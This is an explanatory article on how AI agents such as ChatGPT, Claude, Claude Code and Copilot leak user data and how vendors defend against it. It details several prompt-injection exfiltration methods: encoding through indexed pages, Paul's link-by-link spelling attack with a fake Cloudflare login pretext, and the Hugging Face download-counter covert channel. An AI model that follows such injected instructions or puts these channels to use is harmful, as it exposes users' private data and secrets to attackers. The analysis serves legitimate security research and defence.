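OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a check of each URL's history. A URL that was already public before the conversation, and became public independently of it, is unlikely to contain that user's private data.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the URLs it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before an agent automatically loads a page or an image, OpenAI's software checks whether the exact URL is in the crawler's index. If it is, the agent loads the URL without asking the user.

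If the URL isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and might share information from the conversation. The warning displays the URL, and the user can copy the link or open it anyway.

ShadowLeak's URL would fail this check because it contained one employee's encoded name and address, and no crawler could have found it on a public page. The software only needs to establish that the URL is new and, like Cowork's proxy, doesn't need to recognise the attack. The warning is weaker protection because a person can't easily tell whether an encoded string contains their data.

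Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses the technical paper that OpenAI released with the post. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats a URL as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it into a message. That exception depends on where the URL came from, as does the related rule for Claude's web fetch tool.

OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites as a complete solution for two reasons. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

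Tenable's experience with bing.com supports the first reason. Rehberger's windows.net leak adds a reason missing from OpenAI's post, because the data went to an attacker's account on the trusted domain itself, without a redirect. The index check handles both problems when the data is inside the URL. A redirect link that the crawler has already recorded may still lead to an attacker's site, but it can't carry a secret that wasn't in the link when the crawler found it.

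OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL it loads. A page whose URL passes can still contain false information or another injection.

### Why malware defence has no close equivalent

Many companies subscribe to services that rate websites or list malicious URLs, and a decrypting proxy can use this information to help determine whether a destination is dangerous. OpenAI's check instead tests whether the URL could contain something from the conversation. It will approve a page on an attacker's website if the crawler has recorded that page, which would count as a failure for a reputation service.

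Checking URLs alone would do little against malware, because its author controls the entire request. Malware could put a stolen file in the body of a request to an ordinary public URL, or avoid web requests altogether. When ChatGPT fetches a page, the model supplies a URL and OpenAI's software makes the request. The URL is therefore the main place where a hijacked model could put data, and checking it can give OpenAI a lot of protection.

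The same rule would be impractical on a company's network. Employees constantly open URLs that nobody has used before, such as search results, login pages and links to private documents, and a proxy that refused them all would stop much of their work. An agent researching a question on the public web mostly needs pages that a crawler can find, but the check will still interfere when it needs a page that went online an hour ago or one that a site generates in response to a search.

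### How much data can still get out

ZombieAgent's method can still work under the index check, but the attacker must first publish the prepared pages and wait for OpenAI's crawler to record them. Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper, and he expects that anyone with a fairly large website or blog already has 36 pages in the index. The attacker could then use injected text to tell the agent which page stands for which character.

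The capacity of this channel is easy to calculate. If an agent opens one of 36 pages, and each is equally likely, the choice carries log2(36) bits, or about 5.2. Take a secret of 60 random characters, all lowercase letters or digits, which is comparable to a long access key. It contains about 310 bits. An attacker with more pages can assign each page to a pair or a group of three characters, so that the agent needs fewer fetches:

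| Pages in the index | Characters per fetch | Bits per fetch | Fetches for 60 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 5.2 | 60 |
| 1,296 | 2 | 10.3 | 30 |
| 46,656 | 3 | 15.5 | 20 |

Each increase in the number of pages saves the attacker fewer fetches. Going from 36 to 1,296 pages halves the number of fetches, but the next step requires 36 times as many pages again and saves only ten more fetches. Sixty fetches would be little extra work for an agent that already reads dozens of pages for a report. The figures assume that the model follows the mapping without mistakes, so they are the best case for an attacker.

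Rehberger proposes two measures that would make it harder to use the same page repeatedly. ChatGPT could store each page for a few minutes and answer a second request from the stored copy, or it could refuse to open the same URL twice in one session. In both cases, the attacker's server would log each page only once. Tenable had noticed some caching in 2025, when ChatGPT answered questions about a page without reopening it. Rehberger had not tested whether the new system included either measure.

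If an agent can open each of 36 pages only once, it can leak the most by opening all of them in an order that encodes the secret. There are 36! possible orders, and log2(36!) is about 138 bits, or roughly 26 characters. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened. Each page is then either in the log or not, so 36 pages carry at most 36 bits, or just under seven characters.

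A ban on repeats would therefore protect the 60-character key from an attacker who has only 36 pages, but not a six-digit login code, which contains about 20 bits.

An attacker with more pages can avoid the restriction. Radware's numbered URLs already use a different page for each character in each position. With 36 possible characters and 60 positions, that comes to 2,160 pages. The agent opens 60 of them, once each, and the order of arrival doesn't matter. Rehberger himself suggests that an attacker could expand the vocabulary to thousands of URLs. His measures force an attacker to prepare considerably more, but they do not set a firm limit on how much can leak.

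Limiting the number of fetches would set a tighter limit on how much data could leak. In 2023 Rehberger advised OpenAI to allow only a handful of images in each answer. If an agent could open no more than five of the attacker's pages, its choices from a set of 36 pages would carry about 26 bits, and from a set of 46,656 about 78. That would protect a long key but not a login code. The limit would have to account for attackers who own several websites, and a low limit would interfere with legitimate research.

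Monitoring is more useful here than it was against ShadowLeak, which needed only one request. An agent that opens dozens of short pages on one site, in an order that makes no sense for the user's question, leaves a detectable pattern. Rehberger similarly noted that the 2023 version was slow and likely to stand out in url_safe's logs. Looking for such patterns is close to the traffic analysis that defenders use against malware, but OpenAI has to do it because the requests leave from its servers.

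### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a setting that prevents the attacker from observing which pages the agent reads. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts. The company says the setting is for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it.

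In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. Rehberger's caching proposal would hide only repeat visits from the attacker's server, whereas Lockdown Mode also hides the first. A hijacked agent can still choose among 36 pages, but the choice never leaves OpenAI's network, so this channel's capacity falls to zero.

OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the other restrictions. The mode turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and users can't give code written in its Canvas editor network access. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and actions that make changes in connected apps, where these conflict with its protections, so the shopping agent and the finance feature stop working.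 When the mode reached personal accounts in June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that these accounts could still use connectors whose data OpenAI had already copied, because searching that data sends no live request.

In managed workplaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators must choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see, even in a trusted app. Anthropic treats each allowlist entry as a capability grant for the same reason.

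The mode leaves memory, file uploads and conversation sharing available, and doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Injected text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answers. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, and warns of risks from enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques.

The security company Check Point has found leaks outside the path that the URL check protects. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a way for data to leave the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. Check Point later found a gap in Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the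 Doors and Left a Window Open*, notes that the data left through a convenience feature that the mode's restrictions did not cover. Turning off a list of features protects users only if the list includes every feature that can make an outside request, and OpenAI keeps adding features to ChatGPT.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes the mode because it targets the part of the lethal trifecta that lets data out. He particularly values that its rules are deterministic, so the decision doesn't depend on an AI model that an attacker could manipulate. But he also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. The index check supports this inference because it can still let some data out, since by default an agent can make live requests to any page in the index.

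With the mode on, ChatGPT may give outdated answers and can't do some of its most useful work, including Deep Research on a mailbox, the task that ShadowLeak exploited. Users with personal and small business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat when they need a blocked feature. If they do so to research their email alongside the live web, that chat again has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

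## Claude's web fetch tool and the page that persuaded it to spell out a name

OpenAI's index check depends on whether a URL was public before the conversation began. Anthropic's rule for web fetch, the tool Claude uses to read web pages, depends instead on whether the URL has already appeared in the conversation. In July 2026 the developer Ayush Paul published a way to leak a user's personal details without breaking Anthropic's rule. An exception in the rule left a channel open, but Paul also had to give Claude a reason to use it.

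### Which URLs Claude could open

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) looked for an attack on the ordinary Claude chat assistant that needed no connectors, code execution or experimental settings. Claude's memory supplied the private data. Every day, Claude condenses recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which are added to each new conversation. It can also search the full history. Facts about the user are therefore already in the model's input when it reads a web page, so a chat with web fetch switched on had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

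Web fetch only makes GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page, so an attacker could put data only in the URL. Paul asked Claude to open an address on his own site that ended in his name, and the tool refused. After some testing he worked out that it would open a URL only if the URL appeared in one of these places:

- the user's own message
- the results of a web search
- a link on a page that the tool had already fetched

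Software outside the model enforces this rule. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) says the design had impressed him because it reliably blocks thefts like ShadowLeak, in which a model adds private data to an attacker's address.

The exception for links on fetched pages lets Claude browse, for example from a table of contents to a chapter. The exception was public when Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025. Willison quoted the list of permitted sources, which included earlier fetch results, and was disappointed that Anthropic hadn't limited the tool to URLs from the user. Anthropic's developer documentation, *web fetch tool*, states that Claude may not construct URLs itself, but it also warns developers not to combine the tool with untrusted input and sensitive data, so Anthropic knew that the rule reduced the risk without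 removing it.

### A website that worked as a keyboard

The owner of a page decides which links it contains. Paul made a home page with a link for each letter and asked Claude to follow the one for the first letter of his name. Claude did, and the letter appeared in his server's log. He then had the server generate more pages on demand, so that the page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab" and so on. Claude spelled out his full name in ten steps.

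Each ZombieAgent URL carried one character, and the attacker had to put the characters in order. In Paul's version, every URL repeats the letters so far, so the last entry in the log contains the whole name. Claude also never opens the same page twice, so the limits on repeat visits that Rehberger proposed for ChatGPT would not have interfered.

Paul's method exposed a weakness in using the conversation as evidence of where a URL came from. Claude could not write a URL containing the name, but each time it chose a character, Paul's server added that character to the next set of links. After nine choices, every link on the page began with "ayush-pau". The tool allowed each new URL because it appeared on the previous page, even though Claude's choices had determined what the URL spelled.

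OpenAI's index check would have handled this version better. Each of Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for the hyphen. That allows about 206 trillion (27^10) ten-character addresses, and no crawler could have recorded them all. An attacker would have had to go back to a small set of prepared pages.

*The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026), from the security vendor White Cloud Security, argues that DLP may miss such leaks because the data can move character by character. That is only partly right here, since the final URL contained the name in plain text and a simple search would have matched it. The bigger problem, as with ShadowLeak, is that the AI vendor's servers fetch the page, so the customer has no traffic to search.

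Paul's home city would have been harder for DLP to catch. According to White Cloud Security, Claude inferred it from the name of a hackathon he started in high school, "Queen City Hacks", which uses a nickname for Charlotte. A company can't write a DLP pattern for a fact it has never recorded. If malware had copied the same records, the attacker would have had to work out the city afterwards.

### The reason the page gave

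Until then, Paul had asked Claude to spell out his name as the user. An attacker would have to get Claude to do this through the web page. Simple injections were unreliable, and Paul found stories such as a loyalty membership scheme too contrived to convince Claude.

In the version that worked, Paul made his site look like a coffee shop's and put a fake Cloudflare security check in front of it. Cloudflare protects many websites from automated visitors. On the page, Paul described spelling out the name as a login step for AI assistants and said the procedure was slow because of the fetch tool's limits.

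The page's explanation was partly true. Cloudflare does restrict AI agents on some websites, and its settings had stopped Claude from reading Paul's test site earlier in his experiments. The fetch tool also couldn't open a URL that Claude had written. This restriction, an Anthropic security rule, gave the attacker a believable explanation for a request that would otherwise have looked very strange.

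Paul's server showed the false check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a person who clicked the same link would see a normal website. A user who inspected the page before asking Claude to summarise it would have found nothing wrong. The attack obtained Paul's name, employer and home city, and the conversation looked harmless afterwards.

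When Paul reported the leak, Anthropic told him it had already identified the problem internally, and Willison says that is why it paid no bounty. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, though Claude can still open URLs that the user supplies or a web search returns. The published accounts describe this fix for the chat assistant and don't mention whether Anthropic also changed the version it offers to developers.

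### An open channel and a reason to use it

Paul's tests and Anthropic's fix make it possible to consider the channel and the persuasion separately:

| Can Claude follow links on a fetched page? | Source of the request to spell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paul, as the user | Claude spells his name |
| Yes | A page with a simple injection or a contrived story | Unreliable |
| Yes | A page with the false security check | Claude gives his name, employer and home city |
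| No, since the fix | Any page | The tool refuses the next link |

The channel worked without any deception when the user asked for it, but most of the attacker's stories did not work well enough through the same channel. Paul gives no success rates, so it's hard to tell how much better the Cloudflare story worked than the others, or how often it would work on another user's account.

The persuasion also supplied part of the exfiltration channel. A click on one of the page's 27 links can transmit a letter, but it reveals nothing about the user unless the choice of link depends on something about the user. A malware author creates that dependence by writing code that turns stolen data into requests. Paul had no code on the victim's side, so he had to get Claude to do this. The false login step told Claude which fact to use and how to turn it into a series of clicks.

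Malware runs its author's routine without needing a reason to send data or checking whether the instructions are suspicious. However, it can't gain a new method from an explanation on a web page. It can download another module or receive new orders, as SesameOp did, but someone has to write the code for any method it doesn't already support. Paul taught Claude a new way to send data with a short explanation in English.

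As in the Cowork leak, the attacker still designed the way out, and Claude only chose among links that Paul had prepared.

### The agent as a deceived employee

Four months before Paul's post, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compared an agent to a customer service worker. The worker can give refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie to get them. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed, so it also uses software that caps refunds and flags possible phishing emails.

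OpenAI wants developers to limit agents in the same way, because the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. One example in the post is an email written as a routine work follow-up, which succeeded in half of OpenAI's tests. The company doubts that a filter can catch such messages, because recognising a well-made injection is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

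This comparison predicts much of what happened to Paul. Crude instructions worked poorly and a plausible request under a familiar company's name worked well, as they would with a person. The comparison also gives good reason to expect that a better-trained model will still sometimes believe a false story.

The comparison is less accurate about suspicion, because a person who realises that a caller is lying will normally stop helping, while a model may not. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes ten attempts to plant false memories in a Claude model. In every attempt, the model detected a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the information, but it still stored the false memories in five of them.

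OpenAI advises asking what controls a human worker would need in the same situation, and then building them. That advice probably would not have led anyone to Paul's channel. Few employers would stop a worker from clicking links on a website, because a worker fooled by a false login page will type a name into a form, and employers build their phishing defences around that. Spelling the name through ten clicks is a risk only for an agent whose other ways of sending data are already blocked.

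A cap also works better for money than for information. An employer can accept losing $50 on a false refund, but a cap on the number of pages an agent opens could still allow a short login code to leak.

### Source-sink analysis

OpenAI combines the employee comparison with source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Engineers look for paths from sources to sinks. For an agent, the source is often untrusted content, and the sinks include following a link, using a tool and sending information to a third party.

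OpenAI places its URL check, Safe Url, at such a sink. The company says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url covers the rare cases in which the model is convinced. It gives no figures for either claim. Still, OpenAI treats resistance to persuasion and control of the channel as separate layers, which fits the evidence from Paul's tests.

In Paul's attack, the source was the fetched page and the sink was the request for the next page. The attacker's links passed from the page into the request, and the tool accepted them because they came from that page. An engineer who traced that path would have had a strong reason to remove the exception, as Anthropic later did. Source-sink analysis is therefore more useful here than the employee comparison, because an engineer can use it to examine each thing the agent can do without asking whether a person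 would misuse it.

A basic analysis of a data leak follows a value as a program copies it. Claude used Paul's name to decide which link to open, and Paul's server assembled the letters, so no software copied the name from Claude's memory into a URL. An analysis would find this leak only if it also counted a choice that depends on private data as a transfer of that data.

### The confused deputy

An older comparison is the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it stored usage statistics there. The compiler also let users choose a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

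The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler held that permission for its own work and had no way to indicate that it was now acting for the user. Hardy proposed that the user supply the permission together with the file name. A user without access to the billing file would then have had no permission to supply.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the idea to language models. It contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation. The NCSC therefore regards the model as a deputy that can always be confused, and advises developers to limit the harm with controls that don't depend on the model.

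The comparison shows that Paul's attack used Claude's authority. His website had no access to Claude's memory of the user, so he used the page to get Claude to use its own access for him. The NCSC's advice also implies that a lasting fix would come from outside the model, which is where Anthropic made it.

The confused deputy comparison does not explain why one pretext worked better than another. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file for anyone who typed its name, whereas Paul had to try several pretexts. The risk therefore depends partly on the attacker's skill at writing them, which played no part in Hardy's case.

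Hardy's remedy would also have failed if Anthropic had applied it only to links. A website's owner has the right to link to the site's own pages, so Claude had valid permission to open each one. Claude misused its access to its memory of the user to choose which links to open. To apply the remedy to that choice, the product would have to withhold the memory whenever Claude was acting for the page, but the model processes the user's request and the page's text in one sequence. A vendor could instead remove memory from every conversation that opens a web page, but users would lose personalised help with their research.

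### Whether persuasion matters after the fix

Whatever an agent has been persuaded to believe, it can't leak data through a closed channel. Anthropic's reported fix closed the channel for leaks through links on fetched pages by changing the fetch tool. A page can still convince Claude that it must spell out a name, but the tool won't open the link for the first letter. This rule is also much stronger protection than a model that recognises an injection but still complies half the time.

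But closing the channel also means Claude can no longer follow a link from one page of a manual to the next unless the user provides the address or a search returns it. *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on the personal blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, proposes a compromise: letting Claude follow links only on websites the user has named in the conversation. That would restore some browsing and stop a page Claude found by searching from using the channel. It would not protect someone who asked Claude to summarise Paul's coffee shop site, because that user would have named the site.

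The post also suggests a detector that looks for repeated requests to one website, with each address one character longer than the last. This is ordinary traffic analysis, and it would probably have caught Paul's demonstration if Anthropic had run it. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by using addresses of equal length.

Vendors leave some channels open because agents need them, and an attacker's success through those channels still depends partly on persuading the agent. For example, Claude can open pages from search results, and an attacker can publish pages that a search engine will find. Tenable used Bing's index this way against ChatGPT. A hijacked Claude might leak a few characters through its choice of which results to open, although the attacker would first have to get suitable pages indexed and make Claude search for them.

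The same private data could also leave Claude by other routes. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes an attack by the security company Oasis in which injected text told Claude to search the user's past conversations and upload the results to the attacker's Anthropic account. A ban on following links would not have stopped the upload. *The Read-Only Lie* counts this attack among six Claude leaks disclosed between October 2025 and July 2026, and argues that Anthropic keeps closing single channels while the underlying problem remains. The post calls these six different channels, but the Oasis, Rehberger and PromptArmor attacks all used the Files API with an attacker's key. Its broader point is sound, as the gap that Check Point found in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also suggests.

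Developers who build on Claude can reduce what a persuaded agent can send. Anthropic lets them restrict web fetch to certain domains and set a maximum number of fetches per turn. It also lets them exclude URLs that appear only in the results of tools the developer runs, such as a program that reads a mailbox, so an attacker's email could not supply a link for Claude to open. Anthropic's sample settings allow ten fetches. Under that limit, Claude could have opened Paul's home page and the pages for only nine of the ten letters in his name in one turn.

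## Claude Code and the Hugging Face download counter

Anthropic's Claude Code reads web pages with WebFetch, which is separate from the Claude chat assistant's tool and followed a different rule. WebFetch could ask the user before contacting a website, but Anthropic had approved the model-sharing site Hugging Face in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a flaw in that approval that let an attacker get data out of Claude Code through Hugging Face's public download counts, without needing a server to receive it.

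### What the advisory describes

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-54316. MITRE's entry, *Claude Code* (2026), explains that Anthropic had approved the bare hostname huggingface.co. That approval covered every path, the part of a URL after the hostname that identifies a page or file. Anyone can open a repository on Hugging Face, so the approval also covered an attacker's files.

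Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads and publishes the totals. An attacker could inject text directing Claude Code to request files from the attacker's repositories in a pattern that encodes a secret, then read the secret from the changes in the totals. The choice of file in each request carries information, as the choice of prepared page did in ZombieAgent. The totals reveal less than a server log, though, because they don't show the order of the requests.

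The attacker could obtain any data that Claude Code could access, including files, command output, and environment variables, where developers often store passwords and keys. The approval also overrode the setting that operators use to restrict Claude Code's tools, so teams that had restricted them were still exposed.

Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw, which had affected every version since 0.2.54. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an advisory dated 17 June, credits the security company Novee with reporting the flaw and says that standard automatic updates had already delivered the fix. Neither the advisory nor the catalogue entry explains what Anthropic changed.

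Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* notes that OpenShift Dev Spaces included Claude Code version 2.1.138, and lists no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards. Customers that had no use for Hugging Face could still have blocked the site with an ordinary firewall rule on their own networks, and the requests would have failed even if WebFetch had approved them.

### Severity scores from 5.3 to 9.1

CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, runs from 0 to 10. Anthropic gave this flaw 6.0, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 9.1. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, cautions against comparing the two scores directly, because Anthropic used version 4 of the scale and the NVD used version 3.1.

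Two other scores, GitLab's 6.5 and Red Hat's preliminary 5.3, use version 3.1 and make the disagreement easier to follow. Red Hat, GitLab and the NVD agree that an attacker could read highly confidential data. GitLab assumes that the attack requires some action by a user. The NVD assumes that no action is needed, which raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5 under the CVSS formula, and that the attacker could also alter data, which raises it to 9.1. Red Hat's score is the lowest because Red Hat rates the attack as complex. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) likewise says that the attack isn't simple, since it also depends on misusing an outside service.

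The NVD's position on user action is reasonable, because an agent in an automated workflow can read a stranger's bug report without anyone asking it to. The claim about altering data is hard to justify, because the advisory describes only a way to read data. A score between 6 and 7.5 fits the published description better than 9.1.

Some people have also confused this flaw with more serious ones. The vulnerability-tracking service Intruder collected social media posts about the flaw. One post gives it a score of 10, which is the score of a different flaw, in Google's Gemini CLI, and another says it let attackers run code.

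### A full URL and a rule about the hostname

WebFetch had the entire URL before it sent the request, so Anthropic could have written a much more precise rule than a firewall can enforce. But Anthropic's rule checked only the hostname, which a firewall can usually detect too, so in this case WebFetch protected users no better than a firewall that allowed huggingface.co.

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had published advice to treat each allowlist entry as a capability grant. An engineer following that advice when reviewing the Hugging Face entry would have listed what a visitor can do on the site, including adding one to a public download count.

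Whether testing the whole URL would have stopped this leak depends on what the test looks for. DLP software would have found nothing, since each URL was the ordinary address of a file and contained no part of the secret. OpenAI's index check might also have approved the requests, if its crawler had already recorded the attacker's files. A rule that approved only Hugging Face's documentation pages would have stopped the leak, but the engineer writing it would need to know that requesting a model file changes a public download count.

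Hugging Face's servers update the download counter, and nothing in the URL shows this. WebFetch appeared only to read a file, and security rules commonly treat reading as harmless.

### Three rounds of reports and patches

The download counter leak was the last of three that Elad Meged found in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically when, for example, someone files an issue. Meged is a founding engineer at Novee, which builds AI agents that test customers' security. The agent works on a temporary machine called a runner, which often holds keys that let it change code or use paid services.

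*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) summarises Meged's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. Meged attacked Anthropic's own repository in its default configuration, so Anthropic could not blame a customer's mistake.

In the first round, Anthropic's software ran 23 checks on each command before executing it. The checks treated part of one command as harmless text, but the program that received the command used that part as the location of another program to run. This let Meged run code of his choice on the runner. According to Song's Korean report, an account with no permissions on the repository could trigger the attack by filing an issue.

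Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the command line. In the second round, Meged obtained secrets through commands that the product approved automatically because they only read data. Anthropic patched that too, and in the third round he used the download counts.

SecurityBrief quotes Anthropic's assessment that the exposure could include "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". A repository token lets its holder act on the project's code, so a leak of a few dozen characters could lead to a much larger attack.

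In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says that each patch moved the line between safe and unsafe actions, and that he used that to decide where to look next. Each patch closed the hole he had reported, so he doesn't consider them careless. He objects that Anthropic paid a bounty for each finding and treated it as a separate bug, although he kept breaking the same part of the design.

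He says the last leak involved no connection to an attacker, no writes and no logs. He is right about the connection, because Claude Code contacted only Hugging Face. The claims about writes and logs can be true only of the victim's side, since Hugging Face had to register each request to change the download total.

The sequence also makes patching look more effective than Meged's comments suggest. In the first round he could run any code on the runner, while in the third he could send out small amounts of data through a counter. The patches had greatly reduced what an attacker could do, even though the remaining leak was harder to detect. But patching could not prove that no other leaks remained. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a separate flaw in the same GitHub Action that might let an attacker steer the agent's file-reading tool towards sensitive files on the runner.

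Meged found related problems in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, where one stage of the product labelled something safe and a later stage relied on that label in a riskier setting. He recommends checking safety again at the point of use. For example, a command that only reads data is no longer safe if the workflow publishes its output. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google changed its trust model for automated use and that OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow.

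A second check would have helped against the Hugging Face leak only if it examined something new. Comparing the hostname with the same list again would have produced the same answer.

Customers also need to know which version contains a fix. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws, but 송 found no CVE number and no published fixed version for the first-round flaw in Claude Code. A security team can look up whether its copy is safe from the download-counter leak, but not whether it is safe from the more powerful first-round attack.

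### Lampson and the confinement problem

The download counter is an example of a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in his 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants what Lampson called confinement, meaning that the program does its job without passing the data to anyone else, including the program's owner.

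Some leaks are easy to anticipate, such as saving a copy of the data or sending it in a message. Lampson also pointed out that the program's owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, so the program could encode data in the amount it charges. It could also use what he called a "covert channel", for example by varying how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the changes in speed.

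Like Lampson's bill, Hugging Face's download total is a record of use that the owner is supposed to receive, and it can carry a message if someone controls the use. The CVE entry classifies the flaw as a "covert storage channel", a later term for a leak in which one program changes a stored value and another reads it.

Lampson's suspect was the program's author. When an agent is hijacked, the customer trusts the vendor that wrote it, and the suspect is a stranger whose text the agent follows. Lampson's analysis still applies because it concerns what a program can reveal, regardless of why.

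### Why limiting capacity is more realistic than removing every channel

Lampson's strict solution was to let the customer control everything the program puts into these channels. The system would have to make the program's use of the computer look the same whatever data the program processed. He recognised that this could be expensive, and suggested that a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit the channels' capacity instead.

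The strict solution is even harder to apply to a coding agent. Programmers need the agent to install packages, and public registries such as npm also publish download counts. Other sites display view counts or the time of the last visit. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode closes this kind of channel for browsing by serving stored pages, but a programmer can't do much with an agent that never contacts a live service.

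A limit on the number of requests, like the one Rehberger suggested for ChatGPT's images, restricts every leak that depends on which files or pages an agent requests, including leaks through channels nobody has discovered. It applies whether the attacker reads a server log, a download total or some other public number. But a coding agent may legitimately need hundreds of requests, so a vendor might set a low limit for sites the task has no clear reason to use and a higher one for the project's usual package registry.

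Under the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, a covert channel of less than one bit per second is acceptable in most settings, and one above 100 bits per second is considered high bandwidth. At one bit per second, leaking a 1 GB file would take more than 250 years, but the 60-character key from the ChatGPT example, which is about 310 bits, would take just over five minutes.

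A speed limit that protects a database can therefore fail to protect a key. Short-lived keys, which Darktrace recommends to guard against theft, also help against slow leaks. GitHub's automatic token for a workflow expires when the job ends, so an attacker who takes longer than that to read it can't use it. A permanent API key on the same runner stays valid, so a slow leak may be enough to steal it.

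### Malware on trusted public sites

Malware authors have long used well-known public sites to avoid running their own servers. In 2015 the security company FireEye described Hammertoss, a backdoor that looked for a new message on Twitter each day. The message led it to an image with hidden commands on a site such as GitHub. Hammertoss then uploaded stolen files to a cloud storage service. A defender who watched only for unfamiliar or disreputable destinations would have missed both the commands and the uploads.

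Many attackers use a public site for only part of this. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a malicious repository that posed as an OpenAI release. Its program fetched a hidden address from a page on JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing text, and used it to obtain the next command. Security professionals call such a page a dead drop resolver. The attackers could deliver different malware by changing the page, without touching the repository. But the stolen data went to a domain outside these public services, and a defender could block that domain once somebody had identified it.

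The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, and The Hacker News reports a suspicion that the attackers had inflated the number to make the project look trustworthy. Inflating a download count and using one to send data both rely on outsiders being able to raise a number that everyone can read.

The Claude Code leak shares the main advantages of these malware techniques. The attacker uses a reputable site, needs no server, and can collect the result by viewing a public page. As with the malware, the site's operator can interfere, for example by disabling the attacker's account or repository.

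Content inspection might catch a file that Hammertoss uploaded, if a proxy decrypted the traffic and the malware hadn't encrypted the file itself. Claude Code's requests contained no stolen content to inspect, so a defender would have to notice a pattern across many requests, such as repeated visits to obscure repositories unrelated to the task.

Malware could also use download counts, but a malware author would seldom have a reason to, because a program that can make any request can upload a whole file at once. Meged turned to the counter after Anthropic had closed faster routes. He chose the route himself, as a malware author would, but he was limited to requests that WebFetch would make without user approval.

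## Microsoft Copilot and data that leaves through permitted email and images

Claude Code's WebFetch tool sent the requests that changed Hugging Face's download counts, so Anthropic could stop that leak by changing WebFetch. But a hijacked agent can also leak data without contacting an outside site itself, by writing an image address or link that contains the data. Another program then contacts the attacker when it displays the text. The early ChatGPT image leaks worked this way, as did several leaks researchers demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot assistants in 2025 and 2026.

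### A message from the agent to its own user

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that can search a user's email and files, write documents, send email and post in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service. It can open anything its user can. It runs in Microsoft's cloud, mostly on Anthropic's Claude models, but is a different product from Claude Cowork. Microsoft tells users that Copilot Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams.

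In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that, as an exception, Cowork immediately sends messages addressed to the user, who has no setting to change this.

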